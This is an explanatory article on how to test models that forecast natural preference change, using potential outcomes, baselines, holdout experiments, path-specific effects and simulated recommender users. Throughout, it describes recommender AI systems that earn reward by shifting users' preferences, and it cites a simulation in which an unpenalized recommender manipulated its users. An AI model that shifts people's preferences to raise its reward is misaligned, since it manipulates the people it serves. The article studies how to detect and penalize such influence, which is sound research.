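# How to test models of natural preference change when the alternative preferences can never be observed

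## What the model predicts and why the prediction cannot be observed

A preference-dynamics model predicts how a person's preferences will change over time, given what that person encounters. Economists, political scientists and psychologists have built many such models. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, need them because a system that picks people's videos or answers their questions can also change what those people want. If its designers reward it for keeping users satisfied, it can earn more reward by making them easier to satisfy. Several proposals for preventing this compare a person's preferences with those the same person would have had without the system. Nobody can observe those alternative preferences, so the safeguards depend on how accurately a model predicts them.

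Much alignment work avoids the problem by treating preferences as fixed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes two ways this happens. Designers either adopt one set of values as a permanent target or fit an assistant to whatever preferences they currently infer from its user. Allowing for preference change is more realistic, but then somebody has to forecast how people will change.

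### One user, one year

Ana, an imagined user, installs a video app in January because she likes cooking videos. The app's recommender system, a program that chooses which videos to offer her, learns from her clicks. By December she picks political commentary most evenings. But during the year there was also an election, Ana changed jobs, and her closest friend joined a political party. Whether the app changed what she wants depends on what she would have wanted in December after a year without its recommendations. She might still have wanted cooking videos, or she might have become interested in politics anyway, a month or two later.

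*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers, $u_t$. Each item, such as a video, is described by a list of the same length, $x$, and its value to the user is $u_t^\top x$, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. If the only two entries are cooking and politics, Ana's preferences might change from $(0.9, 0.1)$ in January to $(0.2, 0.8)$ in December. The value to her of a purely political video, $(0, 1)$, would then rise from 0.1 to 0.8.

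The system's policy, $\pi$, is the rule that chooses Ana's next menu of videos based on everything she has seen and picked so far. The baseline is the condition that stands for "without the system". Natural preference change is the path her preferences would have followed under the baseline. The points on that path are her counterfactual preferences, because she spent the year under $\pi$.

Carroll and colleagues build their preference-dynamics model from logs of menus and choices. A neural network reads a user's history and outputs a belief about the user's next preferences. An assumed choice model, a formula for how people choose given their preferences, converts that belief into a predicted choice. The network is trained by comparing this prediction with the actual choice. To forecast a year under another policy, the designer uses the network to estimate Ana's preferences, generates a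 menu with that policy, draws a simulated choice, adds it to her history and repeats. Many such runs give a probability distribution over her preferences at the end of the year.

### Where three proposals use the model

In their 2022 paper Carroll and colleagues put the forecast into the recommender's training objective. The recommender maximizes the expected value of

$$u_t^\top x_t + \nu_1\,u_0^\top x_t + \nu_2\,n_t^\top x_t.$$

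Here $x_t$ is the item Ana picks at time $t$, and the first term is its value to her by the preferences she has at that moment. The other two terms are the item's value by her initial preferences, $u_0$, and by her natural ones, $n_t$, weighted by $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$. Her "natural" preferences are those she would have had with a random recommender. A political video that Ana enjoys in December loses points if she would naturally have stayed with recipes. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would have used the preferences of a user with access to all content, the capacity to process it and full control over their own development. No such user exists to supply data, so they settled for random menus, which at least remove the recommender's agency.

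*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from recommenders to AI systems in general. The paper uses $\theta_t$ for everything that affects how a person evaluates outcomes at time $t$, including beliefs and emotions. Natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over whole paths of $\theta$ when the AI follows an inaction policy, which means it always does nothing. The AI influences the person if its policy produces any other distribution. One objective based on this definition evaluates each outcome by the standards the person would have had at that moment under inaction. An AI that optimizes this objective forgoes help that would improve on the person's natural development, and it can still be rewarded for some influence. A stricter objective permits only policies that leave the distribution unchanged,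 and in most of the paper's examples its only optimal policy is to do nothing.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses the term "delicate state" for a part of the world that designers struggle to write a reward for and that deliberate action can easily harm. Preferences are a leading example. The paper proposes crediting an AI only for the effects of its actions that do not run through the delicate state. To score a candidate action, the designer calculates the return it would earn if preferences took the distribution they would have had under a default action. Recommending a political video to Ana then earns credit for her enjoyment tonight, but not for the extra clicks that follow because she has grown fonder of politics. The AI may still change her preferences as a side effect, but it has no incentive to do so on purpose.

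### The choice of baseline

These proposals use different baselines, and "natural" changes its meaning with each.

Having no system is closest to the ordinary sense of "natural". But Ana would still have filled her evenings with something, perhaps television or a rival app with its own recommender. Inaction is also harder to define for some systems than for others. A recommender can stay switched off, but it is unclear what a chatbot would do to be inactive when a user has just asked it a question. Carroll and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that their inaction policy is difficult to ground in practice, and they advise more caution about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

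A random recommender is easy to specify, and a platform could run one. It has no aim, but it still affects users. Its menus reflect the catalogue, so if the catalogue is two thirds football clips, about two thirds of what Ana sees will be football clips. Farquhar and colleagues simulated users who, by assumption, grow more interested in whatever they see, and even a completely random policy changed those users' preferences.

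Most studies of social media use a chronological feed as the baseline, which lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), for instance, compares it with X's algorithmic feed. The chronological feed has its own biases. It rewards accounts that post often and has no defense against spam, as *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) points out. On YouTube or Spotify, a feed of every new item would be useless.

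A subtler problem is that a chronological feed depends on whom the user follows, which earlier recommendations helped to decide. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* illustrates this with a small simulation of 100 accounts whose interests all come from the same distribution. For 50 rounds, a ranking algorithm favors some of the accounts, and users follow each account they see with a probability of 5 percent. The essay then measures how much more exposure the favored accounts get from the algorithm than from a chronological feed. When the algorithm's current favoritism is small, the figure is below one, as though the algorithm were holding those accounts back. Even when the favoritism is very large, the figure barely exceeds one, because the chronological feed already includes the advantage the accounts gained from past recommendations. Likewise, if Ana switched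 to a chronological feed in July, she would still get the channels to which the recommender had already led her. *Algorithmic Displacement of Social Trust*, also from the Knight Institute, objects more generally that defining amplification as departure from a baseline feed treats the baseline's own choices as neutral.

The default action in Farquhar and colleagues' proposal raises a similar question about time. Their preferred method forecasts preferences under a trusted default policy, starting from the person's state when the AI acts. If the AI acts in July, the comparison starts with Ana as she is then, including any effects of six months of recommendations. An inaction policy that runs from the beginning starts with Ana as she was in January. These two baselines can lead to quite different conclusions about the same system, so a baseline must specify a start date as well as a feed. It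 must also specify which feed other users have. Stray and colleagues note that people post differently when an algorithm changes, so a user with a chronological feed on an otherwise algorithmic platform sees different posts from a user on a platform where everyone has a chronological feed.

An experiment cannot determine which baseline is right. Suppose a company randomly assigns new users to its recommender, a chronological feed, random videos or no app, and after a year the shares who prefer politics are 50, 35, 25 and 20 percent. The recommender's effect is then 15, 25 or 30 percentage points, depending on which alternative is the baseline. All three figures are correct, and a larger sample would only make each one more precise. Stray and colleagues reviewed the candidate baselines for measuring amplification and found that none is "an obviously natural or impartial point of comparison".

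The designer still has to judge what the comparison is for, as Kanwal and Tran (2026) make explicit in *Constructive Alignment*. They propose limiting the distance, summed over time, between a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy and under a baseline policy. For many systems the baseline might be minimal intervention, but for an educational system they suggest it could be a human tutor. They also argue that a no-intervention baseline is suitable for limiting manipulation but insufficient where a person's existing course already contains harm, as in addiction. Protecting an addicted user's natural preference change could keep the person addicted.

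Experiments can still show that the choice of baseline matters little in a particular case. Northwestern University (2026) reports that on the social network Bluesky, both a chronological feed and a feed designed to diversify content exposed users to less contentious material than an engagement-based algorithm did. This result concerns exposure, not preferences, but agreement of this kind would give a designer less reason to worry about which baseline to pick. Where baselines disagree, evidence about one does not carry over to the other. For example, correct predictions about people on a chronological feed do not test a model's predictions of what the same people would want with no app.

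### Two separate obstacles

Even after the designer has fixed a baseline, preferences cannot be observed directly. Ana's clicks and her answers to questions can be observed, but both are consistent with more than one account of what she wants. In the conditional logit model used in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the probability that Ana picks an item from a menu of equally common items is proportional to $e^{\beta u_t^\top x}$, where $\beta$ measures how consistently she follows her preferences. The probability depends on $\beta$ and $u_t$ only through their product. If her choices become more one-sided, she may care more about politics, or she may have the same preferences as before and follow them more consistently. Her clicks fit both explanations equally well, so telling them apart requires an assumption about $\beta$.

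*PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which traces changes in preferences through a million records of real engagement, treats sudden bursts of interest as especially hard to interpret. A burst can come from a passing need, curiosity about an event or the start of a lasting interest. If Ana watches forty political videos in the week of the election, a designer cannot tell from that week's log which of these explains her viewing.

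Asking Ana what she prefers helps, but it has its own problems. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research suggesting that people form their preferences while answering, influenced by the wording and the options offered. For example, people favor a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. A survey therefore slightly influences the preferences it measures. The designer must also decide which kind of preference to ask about, since Ana may click on politics every night and sincerely wish she cooked more. Kanwal and Tran separate short-term wants from goals, identity and values, and Carroll and colleagues concede that their $u_t$, which represents whatever drives behavior in the moment, is poorly suited to long-term preferences.

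The other obstacle is that each person lives through only one condition. Suppose an instrument could measure preferences without error, and it measured Ana's in December as $(0.2, 0.8)$. It still could not measure what her preferences would have been after a year on the baseline, because she spent that year on the app. Her January preferences are no substitute, since she would have changed somewhat in any case. Her sister's preferences are no substitute either, because although her sister never installed the app, she differs from Ana in many other ways. Putting Ana on the baseline next year would show how the baseline affects someone who has already spent a year on the app.

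The obstacles need different remedies, and a test that addresses only one leaves the other in place. Better questions and better choice models reduce the uncertainty about what people want now. Randomly assigning some people to the baseline lets researchers observe real lives under it, though those lives are other people's.

### Four things that "validated" could mean

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that checking a model's ability to anticipate behavior "can give confidence in using it" to penalize unwanted shifts. How much confidence it gives depends on which prediction was checked. People use "validation" for tests of at least four different claims about a model, each stronger than the last.

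**The next-choice claim** is that the model predicts what a user will pick from the next menu. Any platform can test this on logs it kept out of training. The test catches some faults. In their simulation, Carroll and colleagues found that a model with the wrong choice model predicted choices less well. But a model can pass and still be useless for predicting natural preference change. Ana's two numbers each moved by 0.7 over the year, or about 0.002 a day. A model that assumes preferences never change, and re-estimates them each morning from her latest clicks, will be off by around 0.002 every day and will look excellent. If it has to forecast the whole year from January, it will be off by 0.7. The logs also come only from policies the platform has run. Under the baseline, Ana would have built up a different history, perhaps unlike anything in the training data, and Carroll and colleagues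 can only hope that logs from many varied policies will let the model generalize to it.

**The population claim** is that the model predicts the distribution of preferences in a population that lives on the baseline, for example that 25 percent will prefer politics after a year. Testing it requires keeping real people on the baseline for that year. The comparison still relies on choices or answers, and choices from different menus are hard to compare. People on a random feed, for example, may pick fewer political videos only because the feed lacks good ones. Kanwal and Tran suggest that where preferences are hidden, we compare what people choose in one fixed situation. In practice, both groups would get the same menu on the same day. Their limit on influence compares averages, so applying it to a whole population requires nothing stronger than the population claim.

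**The group claim** is that the model predicts this distribution for people with given characteristics, such as their age, their starting preferences or their first month of viewing. A model may correctly predict that a quarter of baseline users turn to politics but wrongly predict that they will be young rather than old. An AI that serves individual users and relies on such a model would protect the wrong people from the wrong changes. The 2024 objective that uses natural standards depends on the group claim because it evaluates outcomes for Ana against the distribution for someone who starts where she started. The practical methods of Farquhar and colleagues that forecast preferences from a person's current state also depend on it. The claim gets harder to test as the description gets more detailed. Thousands of baseline users may share Ana's age and taste for recipes, and a few dozen of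 them may also share her first month of viewing, but none match her in every characteristic.

**The individual claim** is that the model predicts the counterfactual preferences of one exposed person. When people talk about manipulation, they usually mean an effect on an individual. An average over people like Ana does not tell us what the app did to her. The formal definitions also tend to concern individuals. The 2022 penalty scores the items Ana picked against the preferences she would have had. Farquhar and colleagues define their objective by holding every background chance event fixed and changing only the action, and they note that experiments cannot identify the resulting effect beyond a single time step. In practice, designers use a group prediction and treat it as Ana's.

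Suppose Ben matches Ana in everything the app recorded, and he also spent the year using it. One model predicts that on the baseline Ana would have stayed with recipes while Ben turned to politics. Another predicts the reverse. Both models make the same predictions for every population and every group that anyone could assemble from the records, so data from people who were actually on the baseline will fit both equally well.

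## Theory: what a randomized experiment can and cannot establish

No experiment, however large, would rule out either model of Ana and Ben. Statisticians explain why with potential outcomes, the results a person would have under each condition an experimenter might assign. Let $U(0)$ be what a user would prefer in December after a year on the baseline, and $U(1)$ what the same user would prefer in December after a year with the system. For simplicity, suppose the preference is always either cooking or politics and a survey measures it without error.

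A company tosses a coin for each new user to decide whether they join the exposed group, which gets the system, or the holdout group, which stays on the baseline. Because the toss does not depend on who the user is, the holdout group provides a random sample of everyone's $U(0)$ and the exposed group a random sample of everyone's $U(1)$. With enough users, the company learns the distributions of $U(0)$ and $U(1)$, as long as one user's assignment does not affect another's preferences. It cannot learn which $U(0)$ and $U(1)$ belong to the same user, because no user is in both groups.

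### How many people the system changed

Suppose that 60 percent of each group prefer cooking in December. The treatment effect, the average difference that the assignment causes, is zero. To find out how many individuals the system changed, let $c$ be the share of users who would prefer cooking under both conditions. The two group totals then determine every other share:

| | Cooking with the system | Politics with the system | Total |
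|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooking on the baseline** | $c$ | $0.6 - c$ | 0.6 |
| **Politics on the baseline** | $0.6 - c$ | $c - 0.2$ | 0.4 |
| **Total** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

The system changed the users whose two preferences differ, and their share is $1.2 - 2c$. No share can be negative, so $c$ lies between 0.2 and 0.6. If $c$ is 0.6, the system changed nobody. If $c$ is 0.2, it changed 80 percent of users, half of them in each direction. If a user's two preferences were unrelated, $c$ would be 0.36 and the system would have changed 48 percent. All of these cases produce the same data. In general, when shares $p_0$ and $p_1$ prefer cooking in the holdout and exposed groups,

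$$|p_1 - p_0| \;\le\; \text{share changed} \;\le\; \min(p_0 + p_1,\; 2 - p_0 - p_1).$$

The lower bound holds because each changed user can shift the total by at most one, so at least as many users must change as the difference between the two totals. The upper bound holds because each changed user prefers cooking under one condition and politics under the other, so the number of changed users cannot exceed the number who prefer cooking, added across both conditions, or the same sum for politics.

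Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives a similar example from product testing. If half of the users shown each version of a page click on it, the new version may have affected nobody, or it may have made half of all users start clicking and the other half stop. Kallus proves that even unlimited data cannot determine the share of people whom a change makes worse off, unless people with the same recorded characteristics would all have the same outcome under at least one of the conditions. Kallus therefore argues that a change with no average effect cannot be assumed harmless.

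The 80 percent figure requires a strange system, one that turns every natural politics fan to cooking and two thirds of the natural cooks to politics. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) points out that bounds of this kind are reached only in extreme cases. Most designers would guess a much lower figure, but that guess rests on beliefs from outside the experiment. One such belief is comonotonicity, which *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026) uses to determine how potential outcomes are paired. Here it means that whoever would be most drawn to politics on the baseline would also be most drawn to it with the system, and so on down the ranking. The data fit both this assumption and the reverse ranking perfectly, even though the share changed is exactly zero under the first and 80 percent under the second.

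Information about users, such as their preferences at sign-up, narrows the range. Suppose that half of the users preferred cooking when they signed up and half preferred politics. Among those who began with cooking, 90 percent of the holdout group and 70 percent of the exposed group prefer it in December. Among those who began with politics, 30 percent of the holdout group and 50 percent of the exposed group prefer cooking in December. The overall share preferring cooking is 60 percent in both groups, as before. But the formula now gives a range of 20 to 40 percent changed among users who began with cooking and 20 to 80 percent among those who began with politics, or 20 to 60 percent overall. So the system changed the preferences of at least a fifth of its users, even though its average effect was zero. Kallus shows that calculating the range for each subgroup and averaging the results gives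 the narrowest range the data allow.

Some safeguards do not need the pairing. The 2024 definition of influence by Carroll and colleagues compares only distributions, and a randomized experiment can test whether two distributions differ. However, the definition does not cover a system that moves equal numbers of similar people in opposite directions.

### Scoring forecasts in the holdout group

The company can observe $U(0)$ for members of the holdout group, because they live through the baseline year and it can ask them in December what they prefer. A designer can therefore test the preference-dynamics model on individuals. Before the coin toss, the designer fixes the model and stores a forecast for every user, such as a 70 percent probability of preferring cooking after a year on the baseline. A year later, the designer compares each holdout member's forecast with that member's answer.

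One comparison checks whether the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that about 70 percent of the users with a 70 percent forecast turn out to prefer cooking, and likewise for every other forecast. A model can pass this check without distinguishing between users. If 60 percent of the holdout group prefer cooking, a model that gives every user a 60 percent forecast is calibrated.

A proper scoring rule catches this. It is a penalty that a forecaster minimizes, on average, by stating the true probability. The best known is the Brier score, $(q - y)^2$, where $q$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the user prefers cooking and 0 otherwise. If the true probability is $p$, the expected penalty is

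$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2,$$

which is smallest when $q = p$. In the example, forecasting 60 percent for everyone earns an average penalty of 0.24. Forecasting 90 percent for users who began with cooking and 30 percent for the rest earns 0.15. A model that assumes nobody ever changes, and so forecasts 100 and 0 percent, earns 0.20. That kind of model looked excellent when it had to predict only the next choice. Over a year it loses to a model that allows for change.

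The score ranks models, but it has no known pass mark. The term $p(1-p)$ comes from things in people's lives that the records cannot predict, so no model that uses those records can remove it. A penalty of 0.15 might be the lowest possible, or a model that uses another pattern in the same records might lower it to 0.10.

Random assignment then lets the designer apply the result to exposed users, whose natural outcome nobody will see. Exposed users with a 70 percent forecast differ only by chance from holdout members with the same forecast. If 70 percent of those holdout members prefer cooking, then about 70 percent of the exposed users would have preferred it on the baseline. This inference would fail if users had picked their own condition, since the preferences of people who seek out a chronological feed may already be changing differently from those of people who don't.

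The experiment tested forecasts for people with Ana's January records, but not for the smaller group who also ended up with her December preference. Ana began with cooking, so her forecast was a 90 percent chance of staying with cooking on the baseline. She was in the exposed group, and in December she prefers politics. Of the exposed users who began as she did, 30 percent now prefer politics, while 10 percent would have come to prefer it anyway. If all of that 10 percent are among the 30 percent, then two thirds of the people in Ana's position would have stayed with cooking on the baseline. If none of them are, everyone in her position would have. The chance that Ana would have stayed with cooking is therefore between 67 and 100 percent, and a larger holdout group would not narrow that range.

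How much this matters depends on the purpose of the model. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, face the same problem with simulations that predict how a real process, such as a patient's physiology, will respond to interventions. They count a digital twin as correct if it gives the right distribution of outcomes for each starting point and sequence of actions. They do not require it to get any single trajectory right, which seems impossible when the process involves chance. The distribution is enough for choosing among policies, but it cannot support claims about what would have happened to a particular individual.

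The holdout test also cannot check part of the method that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022. To estimate an existing user's counterfactual preferences, they first infer the user's starting preferences from later choices made under the recommender, then simulate how those preferences would have changed under the baseline. Holdout data can test the simulation but not the inference as applied to exposed users, because holdout members made their later choices from baseline menus. A survey at sign-up would partly fill this gap, because the designer could compare the inferred starting preferences with the stated ones.

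### Never exposed and stopped now

"Without the system" can describe a user who never had it or one who had it and then lost it. We can divide the year at the end of June and write a 1 for each half spent with the system and a 0 for each half on the baseline. A user who was never exposed then ends the year with $U(0,0)$, one exposed throughout with $U(1,1)$, and one the company moves to the baseline in July with $U(1,0)$.

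The difference can be large. Among users who began with cooking, 90 percent still prefer it if they never get the system and 70 percent if they have it all year. Suppose that the figure is 75 percent for those who lose it in July. Of the 20 points by which the system lowers the share over the whole year, 15 are a lasting effect of the first six months and only 5 come from keeping it on after June. A designer who treated the 75 percent as natural would miss the lasting effect, and using the 90 percent to predict preferences after a July shutdown would overestimate the share by 15 points.

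The distributions an experiment reveals depend on when users are randomized. Randomizing new users in January reveals the distributions of $U(0,0)$ and $U(1,1)$, but not $U(1,0)$, because nobody in that experiment switches from the system to the baseline. Randomizing existing users in July, which is a withdrawal experiment, reveals $U(1,0)$ and $U(1,1)$, but not $U(0,0)$, because everyone in it has already had six months of recommendations. The July experiment also includes only people who still use the app, and nobody can tell which members of a holdout group would still be using it had they received recommendations. A company could get all three distributions from one experiment by randomizing new users in January and then randomizing each member of the exposed group again in July.

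Even that covers only one switching date. Cornish and colleagues' definition of correctness covers every possible sequence of actions. If the company could switch the system on or off each month, there would be $2^{12}$, or 4,096, possible sequences in a year. An experiment can test a model on a few of these, but the designer has to assume that a model that is right about those is also right about the rest.

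Carroll and colleagues (2022) distinguish "future preference estimation", which forecasts what existing users will want under a new policy, from counterfactual estimation, which aims to "turn back time" and estimate what users would have wanted if a different policy had been in place from their first interaction. They warn that future preference estimation can miss harm already done, because earlier policies may have pushed existing users to extremes. Their training penalty requires counterfactual estimation with a random recommender as the alternative policy, so the matching test is a holdout group that receives random recommendations from day one.

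Natural reward evolution, as Carroll and colleagues defined it in 2024, also concerns people who were never exposed, provided that the model's first time step is the user's first day.

The proposal by Farquhar and colleagues concerns people who stop using the system now, since its forecast restarts from the user's current state at every decision. Any side effects of tonight's recommendation on Ana's preferences therefore become part of tomorrow's starting point. A holdout group that never had the system cannot test such forecasts for experienced users. Testing them requires withdrawing the system from some current users, ideally at several dates, since a forecast that works for users of one month may fail for users of three years.

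### Effects that exclude one path

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond a single time step, experiments cannot identify the effect that their objective rewards, meaning that even unlimited experimental data would not determine its value. This limit has a related cause. The effect is path-specific, which means it is the part of an action's effect that travels along chosen causal routes.

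To see the difficulty, suppose that tonight's recommendation can lead Ana to follow a political channel, and that following it affects her clicks next month in two ways:

- recommendation → channels she follows → clicks
- recommendation → channels she follows → preferences → clicks

Along the upper route, the channel puts political videos in front of Ana, while along the lower route it makes her fonder of politics. The objective should credit only the upper route. To calculate that credit, the designer needs to know what Ana would click if she followed the channels she would follow after the political recommendation, but had the preferences she would have developed from the channels she would follow after the default recommendation. Ana is never in that situation. Even an experimenter who could set people's preferences directly would have to know which preferences to give each person, and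 that again depends on the pairing of potential outcomes.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, turned this into a general criterion. Look for a variable that meets three conditions:

- A credited route leads from the action to the variable.
- A credited route leads from the variable to the outcome.
- An excluded route also leads from the variable to the outcome.

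They call such a variable a recanting witness because it has to take different values for the two routes, like a witness who changes a story. If there is one, no set of experiments can identify the effect. Otherwise, experiments can identify it, provided that no hidden factor influences more than one of the variables. (Farquhar and colleagues' restatement of this criterion contains a stray negation that reverses it.) In the example, the recanting witness is the set of channels that Ana follows. In Farquhar and colleagues' general model, it is the part of the world, other than preferences, that the first action changes.

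Avin and colleagues illustrate the criterion with AZT, an AIDS drug. In their example, the drug can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Researchers might want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics only as they would have without AZT. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, because it affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. Researchers could answer the same question about painkillers, because in the example headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

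Their proof constructs two models that predict the same results for every possible experiment but give different values for the path-specific effect. The proof also applies to the channels. A third of users follow a political channel after the default recommendation, and two thirds do so after the political one. Everyone who follows the channel comes to prefer politics, and nobody else does. Next month, users click on a political video if they follow the channel or prefer politics. Half of the users who do neither also click.

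In the first model, the political recommendation changes every user's behavior. The two thirds who would not have followed the channel now follow it, and the third who would have followed it no longer do. In the second model, the recommendation leads only a third of users to start following the channel, while another third follow it regardless and the last third never do. Both models predict that 67 percent of users will click after the default recommendation and 83 percent after the political one. If users had the channels that go with the political recommendation and the preferences that go with the default, everyone in the first model would have either the channel or the preference, so all of them would click. In the second model, a third of users would have neither and half of those would not click, so 83 percent of all users would click. Under the objective, the political recommendation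 would therefore get credit for 33 points in the first model and 17 in the second.

Experiments identify the total effect, which is 17 points in both models, but not how it divides between the routes. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) finds the same pattern in a more general setting, with four routes from an exposure to an outcome. Under standard assumptions, researchers can identify the effects along two of the routes separately, but only the sum of the effects along the other two, which pass through the witness.

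A single time step avoids the problem because the channels have no time to change Ana's preferences, so nothing lies on both a credited and an excluded route. Even then, experiments alone are not enough. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) explains that the usual derivations assume cross-world independence, meaning that certain potential outcomes under one condition are statistically independent of others under an incompatible condition. No experiment can check this assumption directly, because nobody observes the same person under both conditions.

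Stronger assumptions give a single figure, but the figure depends on which assumption is made. If the political recommendation never deters anyone from following the channel, only the second model remains and the figure is 83 percent. If following the channel after one recommendation is independent of following it after the other, the figure is 89 percent. Farquhar and colleagues note that designers can assume this kind of independence in a simulated environment. For real users, the assumption is a guess. Avin and colleagues mention linear models as another exception. If each channel adds the same number of clicks for everyone, whatever their preferences, then averages are enough and the pairing doesn't matter. A designer who accepts none of these assumptions has only a range, here 83 to 100 percent.

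Researchers can also change what they try to estimate. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* describes several alternatives that do not combine incompatible conditions. Farquhar and colleagues do something similar when they draw a user's "natural" preferences from a forecast distribution. As long as the forecast does not depend on the AI's action, the AI has no incentive to change the user's preferences, even if the preference-dynamics model is poor. However, an inaccurate forecast can still lead the AI to choose the wrong recommendations.

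### Refuting a model

These limits apply to proving a model right. Proving one wrong is easier, and Cornish and colleagues recommend that designers concentrate on that. Purely observational data can show that a digital twin is wrong, but cannot show that it is right without strong assumptions, because hidden factors may have influenced who received which treatment.

Suppose no experiment exists, but 30 percent of users have chosen a chronological feed for themselves and 80 percent of those prefer cooking. If everyone had used that feed, at least 24 percent of all users would prefer cooking, since those people already do. At most 94 percent would, since the other 6 percent already use the feed and prefer politics. A model that predicts 97 percent is wrong, whatever made people choose the feed. Cornish and colleagues extend this reasoning to sequences of actions over time and turn it into a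 statistical test with a controlled rate of false alarms. They applied it to the Pulse Physiology Engine, a simulator of the human body, using records of intensive-care patients with sepsis.

A range of 24 to 94 percent is so wide that it can rule out only very inaccurate models. A randomized holdout group instead gives a single estimate with a margin of error, so we can reject a model that predicts 75 percent when the holdout group shows 60 percent.

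Random assignment can refute some claims about the pairing. In the earlier example, the system changed between 20 and 60 percent of users, so a model that implies it changed 10 percent or 75 percent must be wrong. A model must also be wrong if it assigns a natural preference for cooking to 75 percent of the exposed group when only 60 percent of the holdout group have one. It is wrong about at least 15 percent of exposed users, though the designer can't tell which ones.

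An experiment cannot distinguish between models that differ only in how they pair outcomes within those limits, including the two that give different answers about Ana and Ben. A designer can still calculate which choice is best under each model that fits the results. In the channel example, the credit for the political video lies between 17 and 33 points. If another video would earn 10 points under all of these models, the political one is the better choice. If the other video would earn 25, the choice depends on how outcomes are paired, which no experiment can check.

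## Simulations in which the true preferences are known

In a simulation, the program stores each user's preferences as numbers, so a tester can read them instead of inferring them from clicks. The tester can also return a user to January and run the year again with a different recommender. Both are impossible with Ana, and together they let the tester compare a model's predictions with true counterfactual preferences, even for a single user.

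Carroll and colleagues therefore tested their 2022 method on simulated users.

### The simulated users

The simulation represents preferences and items as directions on a circle, divided into 36 steps of 10 degrees. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference, so it is 1 when they match and −1 when they are opposite. Users choose from menus according to the conditional logit model, but they follow some preferences more consistently than others. The consistency parameter $\beta$ peaks at 4 for preferences around 270 degrees and has a lower peak of 1 around 80 degrees. More consistent users get more value from their menus, so a recommender can increase that value by moving users' preferences toward these two points. Users' preferences start at around 130 degrees.

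The rule for preference change is adapted from *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* by the economists Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in which people partly choose what to want and lean toward preferences that are easy to satisfy. A simulated user expects future menus to contain even more of whatever dominates the current one. The user then rates each possible new preference $u'$ by

$$0.9\,\mathbb{E}[u_t^\top x] + 0.1\,\mathbb{E}[u'^\top x],$$

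where $x$ is the next item the user expects. The first term is the item's value by present preferences, and the second is its value by the new ones. The higher the rating, the more likely the user is to adopt that preference. If a recommender fills the menus with politics, an interest in politics becomes convenient, and some users acquire one.

Carroll and colleagues generated 10,000 histories of 10 steps each and used 7,500 of them to train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. They gave it the menus, the choices and the correct formula for how users choose, but not the preferences or any information about how preferences change. Their benchmark was an oracle, a calculation that uses the true dynamics to make the best predictions possible from the same histories.

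### What the model recovered

Carroll and colleagues' transformer predicted users' next preferences on held-out histories about as well as the oracle did. They then used it to forecast natural preference change, meaning change under a random recommender, although none of the training data came from such a recommender. The forecast for 1,000 users closely resembled what happened to 1,000 simulated users. Under the random recommender, the simulated users' preferences stayed fairly spread out and drifted toward 80 degrees, while a recommender that maximized long-term engagement pulled users toward 270 degrees.

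The model passed this test of the population claim, but the test was easier than it sounds. The random recommender always shows an even mix of the whole circle. In half of the training histories, the recommender showed that same even mix 80 percent of the time. If it drew a new menu type at every step, about 11 percent of those histories ($0.8^{10}$), or about 400 of the 7,500 training histories, contained exactly the menus that the random recommender would have shown. Carroll and colleagues designed the training data this way to represent a platform that has already run something similar to its baseline. A platform that has only run engagement-based ranking would need its model to generalize much further.

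The model generally did somewhat worse at estimating what particular users would have wanted under the random recommender than it did on the other tasks. Carroll and colleagues suggest this was likely because the model had to infer each user's starting preferences from later choices and predict the effects of a policy that differed from those in its training data.

They also used the model to judge two recommenders that they had trained with reinforcement learning, a method that improves a policy by trial and error to maximize its long-run reward. The unpenalized recommender was rewarded only for an item's value under the user's current preferences, while the penalized one was rewarded on all three terms of the 2022 objective, weighted equally. The table gives each recommender's total scores, first calculated from the true preferences and then estimated with the learned model.

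| Value of the chosen items by | Unpenalized, true | Unpenalized, estimated | Penalized, true | Penalized, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| current preferences | 7.49 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 5.42 |
| initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.28 | 6.21 | 5.57 |
| natural preferences | −1.09 | 2.05 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| **Sum** | 6.33 | 8.91 | 16.05 | 14.87 |

A designer with only the estimates would have chosen the right recommender. The ranking also held when Carroll and colleagues trained both recommenders on users generated by the learned model. The true sums were then 3.36 and 15.52, and the estimated sums were 7.17 and 15.15.

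In the row for natural preferences, the model's estimate for the unpenalized recommender has the wrong sign. If their preferences had changed naturally, users would on balance have disliked what this recommender led them to pick, but the model predicted that they would have liked it. The same error appeared for the unpenalized recommender trained on model-generated users (−1.83 true, 1.48 estimated). The two recommenders were so different that even a large error could not reverse their order. But a company that released any recommender with a positive estimated score on natural preferences would have released the one that manipulated its users.

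The model's ranking is also less reliable when recommenders are similar. Judged by true preferences, the penalized recommender trained on the original simulated users scored 16.05 and the one trained on model-generated users scored 15.52, but the model ranked them in the opposite order. We should expect some misrankings like this whenever a designer uses the same model to train and evaluate a system, because training can exploit the model's errors.

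### Choice errors as a warning sign

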